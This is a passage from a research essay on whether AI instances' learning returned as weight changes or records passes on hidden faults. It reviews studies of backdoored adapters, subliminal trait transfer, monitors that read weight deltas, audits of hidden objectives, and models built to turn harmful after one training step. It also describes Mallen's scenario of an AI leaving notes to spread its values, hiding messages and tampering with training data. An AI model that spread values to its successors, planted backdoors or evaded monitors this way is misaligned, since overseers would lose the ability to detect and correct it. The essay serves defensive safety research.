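A more drastic option is to discard everything the instance wrote and keep only what happened. For the billing job, the records kept would be the tables' contents, the insurers' replies and whether each claim went through. The master would then attempt the same tasks itself and learn from the results. Cursor's training on users' reactions partly works this way, because the users' judgments don't come from a copy of the model.

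This removes the instance's own words, which are the most direct route for subliminal learning. The instance still influenced the records by choosing which tables to open and which claims to pursue. Dang and colleagues suspect that a filter can pass on a trait through the data it keeps, and that concern would apply here. Giving the master a random sample of tasks, instead of only those the instance chose, should reduce that influence.

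The outcomes must also come from a source other than a biased copy. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write invented syllables or numbers and a judge model score them. The judge had a favourite animal, and the student's preferences shifted toward that animal even though it received only scores. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the differences between the rewards given by judges with different favourites. They also detected no transfer from a judge built on another model.

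An insurer's decision to pay a claim is therefore safer to learn from than an instance's opinion that it handled the claim well. For work without a clear result, a judge built on a different base model may be the next best choice. Either way, the master has to work out for itself how to do the job, because the keepers have thrown away the instance's explanation of why a claim looked wrong.

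## How much of a weight change can be read

STIFLE found animal preferences in weight changes after keyword filters and a reviewing model had missed them in the text. This counts against the usual objection to returning learning as weight changes, which is that nobody can read them. A person would learn little from looking through 100 billion numbers, but a program can search them for patterns, or run the changed model beside the original and compare what happens inside them. Several groups have tested how much this reveals, mostly on changes they made themselves so that they would know the right answer.

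### A delta with four numbers

Suppose one part of a model turns two input numbers into two output numbers, and learning has changed its weights by a matrix ΔW with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), the change adds (3, 3) to the output, which is three times the input. For the input (1, −1), it adds (1, −1), which is one times the input. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of ΔW.

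To find them, multiply the transpose of ΔW (its rows and columns swapped) by ΔW. The result has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It multiplies (1, 1) by 9 and (1, −1) by 1, and the square roots of those factors are 3 and 1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into pieces in this way:

ΔW = σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input, the matching u is the direction in which the output moves, and σ is the strength of the effect.

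The squared singular values add up to 10, as do the four squared entries, so the first piece makes up 90% of the change by that measure. Learning has mainly changed how this part of the model responds when both inputs rise together. The calculation doesn't show what the inputs stand for, so the direction (1, 1) might mean that a claim looks wrong or that the user likes owls. The singular values alone show even less, because a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) also has the values 3 and 1 but mainly changes the response to the first input. To find out what a direction means, someone has to run the model or compare the delta with others whose effects they know.

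### Size and direction

The size of a weight change is its easiest property to measure. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a model with 1.5 billion weights into a detector of hostile instructions. Some adapters had a backdoor and let through any text that began with a particular phrase. For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated the standard deviation of those sizes, which shows how unevenly the change is spread. In units of 0.0001, the standard deviation was between 1.024 and 1.052 for the four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the 30 with a backdoor. The calculation takes less than a second and doesn't require running the model.

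That perfect separation applies to one 1.5-billion-weight model and one cohort of adapters, all trained for the same task with the same settings. Lelle also tried the statistic on a related 7-billion-weight model, using four clean adapters and 19 compromised ones, and 11 of the compromised ones scored below the highest clean one. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, fell from 1 to about 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The random seed used in training affected the score more than the amount of poisoned data did.

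Even on the original model, the threshold that worked for rank-16 adapters missed every compromised adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A thousand instances doing different jobs would return changes of very different sizes for harmless reasons, so a size threshold would probably be of little use to the people maintaining the master model.

Direction is more informative. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor from it:

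1. They subtract the original weights from the changed ones and apply SVD to two matrices in each layer, keeping the 20 strongest output directions from each.
2. They run the changed model on ordinary text and record, for each direction, the lowest and highest similarity between that direction and the model's activations.
3. When the model is in use, the monitor flags any input that falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it.

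After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the rate of false alarms is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan measured a rate below 1%.

In nine kinds of backdoored model, the monitor flagged 93–100% of the outputs that followed a trigger the first time the trigger appeared. Training had changed all the weights in some of these models. The monitor was less reliable on models trained to forget a subject, where it caught 36–95% of questions about that subject.

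The most informative direction isn't always the strongest. One of the models would answer harmful requests if they contained a secret phrase, and the direction that cleanly separated prompts with the phrase from those without it was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Lelle similarly found that measuring how far a change was concentrated in a few directions barely beat guessing. The monitor also can't react until someone uses the trigger. It could serve as an alarm on a master in service, but it wouldn't warn the keepers before a merge unless their test prompts happened to contain the trigger.

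### Recognising what an adapter was trained for

A program trained on enough labelled adapters may be able to classify a new one. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers. Fourteen came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Paul reversed the preferences, training eight of these adapters to favour harmful answers and six to favour unhelpful ones. Ten more were made without training, by writing a direction for some behaviour straight into the adapter, and four were left over from a pilot.

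A simple classifier separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones perfectly, using the sizes of the weight changes, the spread of their singular values, and how closely their main directions matched those of a typical healthy adapter. The comparison was fair because the two groups differed only in their data, but the test set contained just five adapters. The classifier also separated healthy adapters from the rest, but this is weaker evidence because the healthy ones were trained with a different method, and the classifier may have been detecting that difference.

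Paul also trained a classifier to tell the DPO adapters from the healthy ones, then tested it on the adapters made without training. It rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0. Paul cautions that the adapters made without training had stopped the model from writing coherent text, so other methods might not produce such a complete reversal. Still, a classifier calibrated on one kind of training can be confidently wrong about adapters made another way.

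Adapter files add a complication, because a file can store the same change in infinitely many ways. The four-number delta could be stored with B equal to ΔW and A equal to the identity matrix, or with B doubled and A halved. In general, B can be multiplied by any invertible r×r matrix G, and A by G⁻¹, without changing the product BA. A program that learns from the stored numbers may therefore learn accidents of storage. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, removed the ambiguity first:

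1. They split each factor into perpendicular directions and a small matrix of coefficients, B = QB·RB and Aᵀ = QA·RA. This is a QR decomposition.
2. They multiply the coefficients to get M = RB·RAᵀ. For a rank-16 adapter, M is only 16×16, even if the matrix it changes is 8,192×8,192.
3. They apply SVD to M. Its singular values are those of the whole change, and multiplying its directions by QB and QA recovers the directions of the whole change.
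4. A neural network reads the resulting pieces from every layer and predicts something about the adapter.

In their check, the first three steps together took less than a millisecond, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full matrix. The predictions were best for adapters trained on celebrity photographs. The network predicted which facial features the training pictures had from the weights alone, with an AUC of 0.90. It also predicted language-model adapters' scores on a school science test, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points.

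The network did much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in a language model's training text, with an AUC of 0.61. This was the only test of what the training text contained, which is what a reviewer of returned work would most want to know. The rival methods did no better than guessing, so the SVD step helps, but it doesn't make the text's content easy to read from the weight change.

### Getting the changed model to describe itself

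The most direct approach is to ask the changed model what it learned, but models answer badly without training for it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an extra adapter to improve the answers, a method they call diff interpretation tuning. They first made 4,760 small weight changes, each of which caused a model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a particular code. They attached the adapter to 4,660 of the changed models and trained it to name the topic when asked, then tested it on the other 100. Making the weight changes used for training cost about $75 in computing for one model with 4 billion weights.

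In a harder version, each weight change came from training on 100 news stories that expanded on the same headline without stating it. The describing adapter had to supply the headline. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The table gives average scores for two models with 4 billion weights each.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: asking the changed model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
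| Topic: guessing from 20 ordinary conversations | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Topic: the same, with the secret code supplied | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Topic: describing adapter | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Topic: describing adapter, after training that changed all the weights | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Topic: describing adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Headline: summarising a story the changed model wrote | 3.65 | 4.11 |
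| Headline: describing adapter | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The describing adapter did about as well without the code as the conversations did with it. An AI agent that could question both the original and the changed model did poorly, even with 100 questions. The adapter also named topics hidden behind an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training. This is strong evidence against the claim that weight changes are simply opaque, since the adapter recovered a dormant topic that ordinary questioning almost never brought out.

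But when the group trained a describing adapter to report the three-digit code itself, the adapter got none of the 100 right on any of five models. The group suggests that finding a trigger may be a harder kind of problem, just as it's easier to list what a computer program can print than to find the password that makes it print something. The keepers might therefore learn that an instance had a hidden habit without learning when the habit would appear.

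The describing adapter also failed on kinds of change it had not trained on. An adapter trained on headlines was almost useless at naming topics, and vice versa. Goel and colleagues think more varied training data might fix this. The original task also needed plenty of data, with the score rising from 1.19 after four examples to 3.24 after 72 and 4.78 after 4,660.

### Comparing activations before and after

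Another method needs no labelled examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after training on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which had nothing to do with the training. They proceeded as follows:

1. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in the middle layer from the changed model's, and averaged the difference over all the texts.
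2. They translated this average difference into the words it most resembled inside the model.
3. They added a multiple of it to the changed model's activations while the model answered 20 unrelated requests, which exaggerated whatever training had put there.
4. They gave the words and the exaggerated answers to an AI agent, which could also question both models, and asked it what the training had been for.

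The test covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was a student model from Cloud and colleagues' work on subliminal learning. Compared with agents that could only question the models, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at finding specific details.

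The most relevant case is the subliminal student, which was trained only on lists of numbers but acquired a preference for cats. The words decoded from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a "cozy cat coffee". The agent's description received full marks. Careful readers of number lists had found nothing, so this trait was far easier to detect in the weight change than in the training data. But this was only one model with one strong preference. The method also requires running the changed model, so it reveals the effects of the weight change without interpreting the weights themselves.

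### Objectives that someone has hidden

Auditors also need practice on models whose makers have tried to conceal something. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of such models. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), the builders first train a quirk into a model using transcripts or invented documents. They then train it on examples in which it withstood hostile questioning, which makes the quirk harder for auditors to find.

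*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a method based on training a limited set of parameters exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because each showed its quirk more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. That was sensible for checking the method, but it means the successes came from the models with the most obvious quirks. A disposition that an AI copy picks up by accident while working may be much fainter.

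Merging an adapter into a model doesn't by itself hide what the adapter does. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of a Mistral model and a Qwen model. The researchers planted three objectives in each model, one at a time, by merging in an adapter. One made the model promote an imaginary dessert, another made it argue for Ptolemy's astronomy, and the third made it insert praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

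The auditors predicted each model's activations from features found in a panel of reference models, then examined what the prediction missed. There they found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the model was pursuing its objective as in comparable answers. Suppressing these features stopped the behaviour completely. But the auditors had used prompts that they knew would bring out each objective. Someone who didn't know the objective would first have to find such a prompt.

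The people who maintain the master model have an advantage over many auditors because they hold the original weights. Goel and colleagues point out that a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues denied players the original model, so they could not compute the weight change.

### A month of mixed work

Almost all of these changes came from narrow training, where every example had something in common. Minder and colleagues think this is why the traces are so clear, since a model can lower its error by adding the same push toward cats or cakes to everything it reads. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace mostly disappeared, though sometimes the model also learned the intended lesson less well. They warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones. The hospital instance's activations would probably still suggest billing,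 because all its work involved billing. A habit that came up in one claim out of fifty would be much harder to see.

There is some evidence that the major emphases of broad training can be detected in the resulting weight change. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their directions to three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which their developers had trained to follow many kinds of instructions. Across the three, they found signs of special attention to mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could confirm some of the findings in OLMo's training data, which is public. Nobody knows how much the method missed, though, because there is no complete list of what those models learned.

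Full-rank updates can still be read to some extent. Zhong and Raghunathan keep only 20 directions, 0.24% of those in which a full delta can change an 8,192×8,192 matrix, but their monitor still caught backdoors in fully trained models. This is presumably because narrow training puts much of its effect into a few directions even when it can change them all. The describing adapter did less well, at least on Qwen, where 43% of its guesses after full training got the lowest score and 31% got the highest. W2T depends on an adapter's small factors for its speed, and Paul tested only rank 8.

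Traits that nobody thought to test for are harder to find. A classifier can only choose among the labels in its training set, and Goel and colleagues' describing adapter answered a single question about topics or headlines. The keepers already know that the hospital instance learned about billing, because they sent it there, but they want to know what else it learned. Goel and colleagues suggest that a much better version might one day answer questions such as which of a model's behaviours would most concern its creators, but they haven't built it.

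Activation comparison and singular directions can be used without suspecting a particular behavior beforehand, so they are more useful than data attribution for a first look. They tend to show whatever changed most, so they may miss an unwanted disposition that is a minor part of a month's learning. None of these tests used a weight change from an instance that had spent weeks on real work.

### Many deltas averaged into one

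Merging makes weight changes harder to read because their sum doesn't show what each instance contributed. Suppose one instance returned a delta with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), and another returned one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 2). The first delta responds most strongly to inputs in the direction (2, 1), and the second to inputs in the direction (1, 2). Their sum is the delta from the earlier example, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and it responds most strongly to inputs in a different direction, (1, 1). Many other pairs have the same sum, so no method could recover the original deltas from it.

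Averaging more instances also shrinks each one's contribution. If 1,000 deltas each changed a matrix by the same amount in a separate direction, averaging would cut each change to a thousandth of its strength, and a monitor that kept 20 directions could cover at most 2% of the changes. A change that all the instances shared would keep its full strength and stand out more clearly. Reading a merged delta is therefore best suited to finding dispositions the instances share, such as overbilling.

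For anything rarer, the keepers need to read each delta before merging, which secure aggregation would prevent. None of the methods has been properly tested on mixtures. Han and colleagues state that W2T doesn't yet cover merged adapters, and Paul didn't test adapters trained for two objectives at once.

### Summaries and sources

Even an accurate reading of a delta gives only a label or a summary, without the source. Goel and colleagues trained one of their news adapters on stories about local officials who took money from library renovations to spend on road repairs. The describing adapter's summary was that the officials had delayed the road repairs, and the judging model scored it 3 out of 5. Anyone with the stories could see the error, but someone with only the delta would have no reason to doubt the summary.

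Similarly, the hospital's keepers might be able to tell from the delta that the instance had learned something about disputed claims. The record would show which claims, what the insurer replied, and whether the instance had drawn a sensible conclusion. The cat-loving student is the opposite case, because its record was complete but showed no sign of its preference for cats.

Keepers who train on records can examine both the records and a weight change, since retraining also produces a delta. That delta mixes the effects of all the records, but keepers can train a trial copy on one instance's records and examine that change separately. If the exaggerated answers look suspicious, keepers can use them as the sample answers that data attribution needs to rank the records.

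## Which dormant or self-spreading dispositions each channel passes on

Suppose the hospital instance has learned to approve any claim with a certain billing code, and the curated records contain no such claim. If the keepers add the instance's weight delta to the master at full strength, the new master has exactly the instance's weights and will approve those claims too. If they retrain the master on the records, it learns only from what the instance did with other claims.

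The earlier calculation about imitation suggests that records would then mostly fail to pass on the habit, because a dormant behaviour may hardly affect the answers they contain. Weight changes should therefore pass on more dormant behaviour than records do. Experiments mostly support this, but some of the exceptions apply directly to a master model.

### Abilities that a fresh student leaves behind

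Some of the best evidence comes from work on unlearning, which means training a model to lose an unwanted ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

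The bilingual model still had Korean ability in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it. When both models were trained on Korean text, the bilingual model improved much faster than the English-only model. A third network, which started from random weights and imitated the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The group found a similar pattern with three standard unlearning methods. A fresh network trained on the outputs of an "unlearned" model kept the wanted abilities and was much slower to regain the unwanted one. This worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. For example, one method left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another.

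Training on outputs can therefore fail to pass on something that a copy of the weights would keep. However, a master retrained on records starts from its existing weights, so it keeps any dormant fault it already had, as the bilingual model kept its Korean. The instance started from the same weights, which makes subliminal learning more likely.

The keepers could move the master partway toward a fresh start. Lee and colleagues shrank an unlearned model's weights, added random noise, and retrained the damaged model on the undamaged one's outputs. More damage made the hidden ability harder to recover, but the model then needed more training to repair. In the small models, the strongest setting made the ability as hard to recover as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the computing. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights, a milder version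 lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% and did no better overall than some rival methods. The group thinks it retrained that model on too little text.

### When imitation passes on a dormant behaviour

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a dormant behaviour with a broader change. Some teachers were trained on questions from GPQA, a science test, and others to refuse any request containing a trigger. Students then learned from a teacher's number lists or from its answers to everyday instructions. Some trained on the text alone, and others on the teacher's full probabilities for each token. The figures are average percentages for four students, using the trigger that transferred best.

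| What the student learned from | GPQA score | Refusals when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 26.3 | 0.8 |
| Number lists, text only | 29.4 | 1.1 |
| Number lists, probabilities | 28.2 | 5.0 |
| Everyday answers, text only | 31.1 | 1.1 |
| Everyday answers, probabilities | 31.1 | 57.5 |

The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests, but no student saw an example of these refusals. Students that learned from text picked up almost none of the habit, while one that learned from probabilities refused 85.5% of the time. Students gained knowledge of the science test through every channel, though a three-point gain is only about six of the test's 198 questions.

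Mansurov and colleagues suggest that training a teacher on a test changes its outputs in many places, while a triggered habit changes them only when the trigger appears. A table of the teacher's output probabilities might still show small side effects of the habit. If the habit raised the chance of refusing an ordinary request from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, a hundred transcripts would probably not reveal the change, but every table would. Patel's self-distillation trains the master on tables like these, so it may be the records method most likely to pass on a dormant behaviour.

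Plain text is safer only if the records don't contain the behaviour. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave student models 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained a trigger for a fixed refusal. When the trigger came at the end of the request, Llama and Gemma students learned this refusal almost as well from those 150 examples alone as from a teacher that had it.

The smallest student, Qwen, did need the teacher to have written the ordinary answers in its training data. It refused 62% of triggered requests when the teacher had written them, but only about 10% when people had. The group suggests that a related model's style is easier for a student to learn, which leaves more capacity for the few unusual examples. This may matter for a master, because its instances all write in much the same style as it does.

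A student's habit can also be set off under different conditions than its teacher's. Gemma teachers refused wherever the trigger appeared in a request, but their students refused only when it came at the end. So even if the keepers know exactly what sets off an instance's habit, they should test the master under other conditions too.

Leaving a behaviour out of the records reduces the risk of transfer but doesn't eliminate it. Dang and colleagues found that a deletion habit tied to a trigger didn't transfer, but *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a conditional behaviour that did transfer subliminally. The behaviour survived in full when the researchers joined the main body of a student's network to the original model's output layer, so it was more than a bias toward certain words.

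Using a different base model may not be a complete defence either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of meanings. A month of office work covers a much broader range than lists of numbers do.

### What averaging does to an unwanted change

Weight deltas have some protection of their own, because averaging can dilute a fault. Write each instance's delta as a wanted part and an unwanted part, Δi = wi + ui. The average of n deltas then gives a master with weights

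θ0 + (1/n)Σwi + (1/n)Σui.

If one instance in 1,000 has an unwanted part u, the last term is u/1,000. If ten share it, the term is u/100, and if all 1,000 share it, the term is the full u.

Averaging shrinks rare lessons in the same way. If the keepers raise the hospital instance's λ to preserve something only it learned, they also strengthen the unwanted part of its delta. Adding every delta at full strength would avoid this dilution but multiply a shared fault by 1,000.

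A smaller weight change doesn't necessarily cause a proportionally smaller change in behaviour, and attackers can design changes that survive merging. In *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), merging one compromised model with five clean ones produced an image classifier that gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.42% of images containing the attacker's trigger.

One instance's records are also only 0.1% of the total, but clean records from the other 999 instances may give less protection than that share suggests. Sumit and colleagues cite evidence that the success of planted examples depends more on their number than on their share.

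Dilution also works only once, because every new copy starts with u/1,000 after the merge and the next average won't shrink it. If something in the work doubled the fault between merges, it would return to full strength after ten more merges, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This example is hypothetical.

### Subtracting the unwanted part

If the keepers could estimate u, they could subtract it. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, did this with CLIP, a model that relates images to text:

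1. They took a compromised model with weights θb and trained it further on 2,000 triggered images paired with the attacker's answer, which gave weights θb+t.
2. They used the difference, τ = θb+t − θb, as an estimate of the unwanted direction.
3. They subtracted a multiple of it, θb − ατ, and chose α by testing several values.

On average, this removed 99% of the response to the trigger and kept 96% of the accuracy on ordinary images. On one set of images, the response fell from 99.96% to 0.02%, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 85.6%. When the group didn't know the trigger, it reconstructed a substitute and still kept over 90% of the accuracy. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that the trigger response and the ability to classify ordinary images lie in separate directions in the weights. That partly answers Hanson's doubt that a mind's values can be separated from the rest of it, though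 a response to a trigger is much simpler than a value.

Subtraction did much worse in Zhu's merged models, where the defender doesn't know which delta is compromised. The group instead trains an additional model to resist the kind of internal disturbance that triggers cause, then blends its delta with the merged one. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Triggered images given the attacker's answer | Accuracy on ordinary images |
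|---|---|---|
| Merged, no defence | 98.42 | 63.62 |
| After an existing subtraction method | 64.18 | 42.85 |
| After blending in the protective delta | 0.49 | 58.67 |

The protective delta also worked against an attack designed to evade it, cutting the attack's success rate from 99.96% to 2.38%. It did well against a low-rank attack, but so did two simpler defences. Zhu and colleagues think subtraction fails because the weights that produce the trigger response are hard to separate from those that produce the ordinary skill. This seems to contradict Abdelraheem's result, but separation is probably easier in a single model, especially when the trigger is known.

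Both groups tested only image models, mostly with triggers that made the model mislabel an image. A tendency to overbill would probably be harder to subtract, because it may share many weights with the ability to bill.

### Masters that look alike until they learn

Further training, rather than a trigger, can also activate a dormant fault. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give the same output for every input and still behave differently after one more training step.

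Two models that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. In model P both weights are 1, while in model Q a is 10 and b is 0.1, so both models return their input unchanged. If we train each model for one step on an input of 1 whose correct answer is 2, with a step size of 0.1, both outputs start too low by 1, so each weight rises by 0.1 times the other weight. P's weights both become 1.1, and its output is 1.21. Q's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output is about 11.01.

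In a real network, the same kind of rebalancing between two layers leaves every output unchanged. But someone can choose the rebalancing so that one training step on a given set of harmless data makes the model produce a particular forbidden answer. Even testing the model with unlimited questions beforehand can't rule this out.

The group then trained language models to behave well only until they took one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The table gives percentages for a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

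| When tested | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Recall of facts it had unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| After a step on the same 32 instructions | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |
| After a step on others from the same collection | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 |
| After a step on a different instruction collection | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 |
| After a step on school mathematics | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 |

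An ordinary Llama model barely changed after any of these steps. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises by itself, but they think milder forms might, such as a fault that appears only after many harmless updates. They also found that the amount a model could hide rose roughly in proportion to the rank of the adapter used to hide it, so limiting rank would help somewhat.

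Every retraining or merge updates the master again, and passing its current tests doesn't guarantee that it will behave well after the next update. Bakman and colleagues conclude in a two-page summary of their work that evaluators must examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update. The keepers could give a trial copy a practice update and then test it again. The practice data should resemble the records they plan to use next, because a practice update on school mathematics would have missed almost all of the fault in the Llama model.

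If two instances answer everything identically, their records and probability tables will also be identical, so a master trained on them couldn't inherit a difference that exists only in the weights. A weight delta added at full strength would pass the difference on, but averaging might expose it. For example, averaging Q with an unchanged copy like P gives weights of 5.5 and 0.55 and an output of 3.025 instead of 1, which an ordinary test would catch. The language models in the experiments weren't matched this exactly, so their records could still have differed slightly.

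### Values that favour their own spread

A long-term goal, unlike a liking for owls, might give an instance a reason to influence its successors, because successors that shared the goal would help to achieve it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, May 2025) argues that such values are especially likely to spread from one instance to others, because an instance that has them will try to pass them on. They may start out very rare, but many values that motivate an AI to seek influence are dangerous.

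In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer treats AIs. It usually does little about this, but occasionally leaves a note in a shared memory that makes later copies care more about the issue. Over many rounds, the concern could become strong enough that a copy secretly tampers with the training data of future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

He calls the risk speculative and said in 2025 that there were no clear examples. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* later cited a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This suggests a trait can spread during deployment through text the model reads, but it isn't evidence that an AI tried to spread it.

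The same post reviewed what AI companies had published about their models' risks. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading between instances during deployment, and Anthropic's overall risk assessment didn't refer back to that discussion. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark didn't discuss such spread.

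Anthropic argued that Mythos wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and carrying them out unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects this barrier to disappear soon. It considers such spread the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. Pre-release tests could miss it because the goal might first appear during a particularly ambitious real task.

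### Which channel gives such an instance more room

An instance that wanted to influence its successors would have more direct control over its records than over its weight delta, because it writes much of what the master trains on. It could repeat a point in hundreds of transcripts or describe its failures as successes. A training program calculates the delta from the instance's work, so the instance can't normally choose it, though it might affect the result by choosing which jobs to spend time on. An instance that gained control of the training program could return any delta it liked.

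On the other hand, a weight change would hide such a disposition better. A reviewer could find text written to persuade later copies, while the methods for reading weight changes tend to show only the largest changes. Mallen recommends keeping shared memories in readable text for this reason, but warns that AIs may easily hide messages in the text and that readable memories may work less well.

The keepers can reduce the instance's control over records by discarding its words and training on outcomes instead. Mallen makes a related point about training on human feedback. People decide how much to reinforce each behaviour, so an AI has no intended way to send a message to later copies. To send one, it would have to behave strategically during training, and even then it might not pass on anything specific.

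A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that scheming would spread much through written memories. The commenter argues that memories compete less intensely than behaviours do in training, and that while the weights stay fixed, it is very hard to find a text that turns a current model into a schemer. The commenter expects careless work and cheating to spread first, because those faults already appear in training.

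Mallen answers that an AI has more reason to think ahead in deployment, because its work there continues to matter after each update. An AI that cares about a project therefore has a reason to protect its current goals from being trained away. The commenter accepts that AIs may think more about the long term in deployment, but doubts that this would lead to scheming as long as their memories are stored as text.

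That reassurance applies less to a master model than to agents that keep notes. The commenter's argument depends on the model staying fixed, but retraining on records and merging deltas both change its weights. The disagreement is about AIs that nobody has yet observed, and neither side offers an experiment.

Some of Mallen's precautions would be useful whichever side is right, such as having a copy of the AI without the shared memories monitor the others. The keepers could use the original master as the monitor, since it has inherited nothing from the instances. It might miss faults that only someone familiar with the hospital's work would recognise, but it could not have picked up a value that spread among later copies.

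## How much information each channel carries

File sizes seem to support Hinton's claim that sharing weights is a very efficient way to share learning. In the running example, a full delta is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits, while a record of 1 million tokens is 4 megabytes. A program that predicts text well can compress the record, because a token it gave a 1 in 8 chance takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to store, and more likely tokens take fewer. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token gives a well-trained model about 3 bits of new information. At one bit per character, which is close to that estimate, the record shrinks to 0.5 megabytes, and the delta is 400,000 times as large.

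But a large file may contain very little new information. If an instance read one sentence and took one training step, its full delta would still be 200 gigabytes.

### A limit on what a delta can hold

Let W stand for facts about the world that the master lacks, such as which of the hospital's dates are wrong. Let E be everything the instance experienced, including its own actions and their results. The training program calculates the delta from E, the starting weights θ0 and some random numbers R, which it uses, for example, to shuffle the examples:

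Δ = g(θ0, E, R)

The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. The keepers already have θ0, so every quantity below is conditioned on it.

1. A calculation can rearrange or discard information about the hospital, but it can't create any. So I(W; Δ | θ0) ≤ I(W; E, R | θ0).
2. The random numbers have no connection to the hospital or to what happened there, so they add nothing. I(W; E, R | θ0) = I(W; E | θ0).
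3. Therefore I(W; Δ | θ0) ≤ I(W; E | θ0).

By the data-processing inequality, if a 0.5-megabyte record is enough to describe everything the hospital instance experienced, the instance's 200-gigabyte delta contains at most 0.5 megabytes of information about the hospital. The keepers could recompute the rest of the delta from the starting weights, the record and the training settings.

The delta will often contain less information than the record. In the earlier one-weight example, two different jobs could have produced the same change, and only the record would show which job had produced it.

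An operator can add a little information by choosing among deltas. Suppose the operator trains eight copies on the same record, asks the hospital's staff which one works best, and returns that one. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N candidates adds at most log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight copies. It also points out that one bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how useful they are.

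A complete record is therefore at least as informative as the delta, and the records channel loses information only when someone omits or shortens part of the record. Losing information can even help. In the office-task experiment described earlier, the agents did better when their messages were condensed from roughly 84,000 bits to 6,000.

### Where a delta can still carry more

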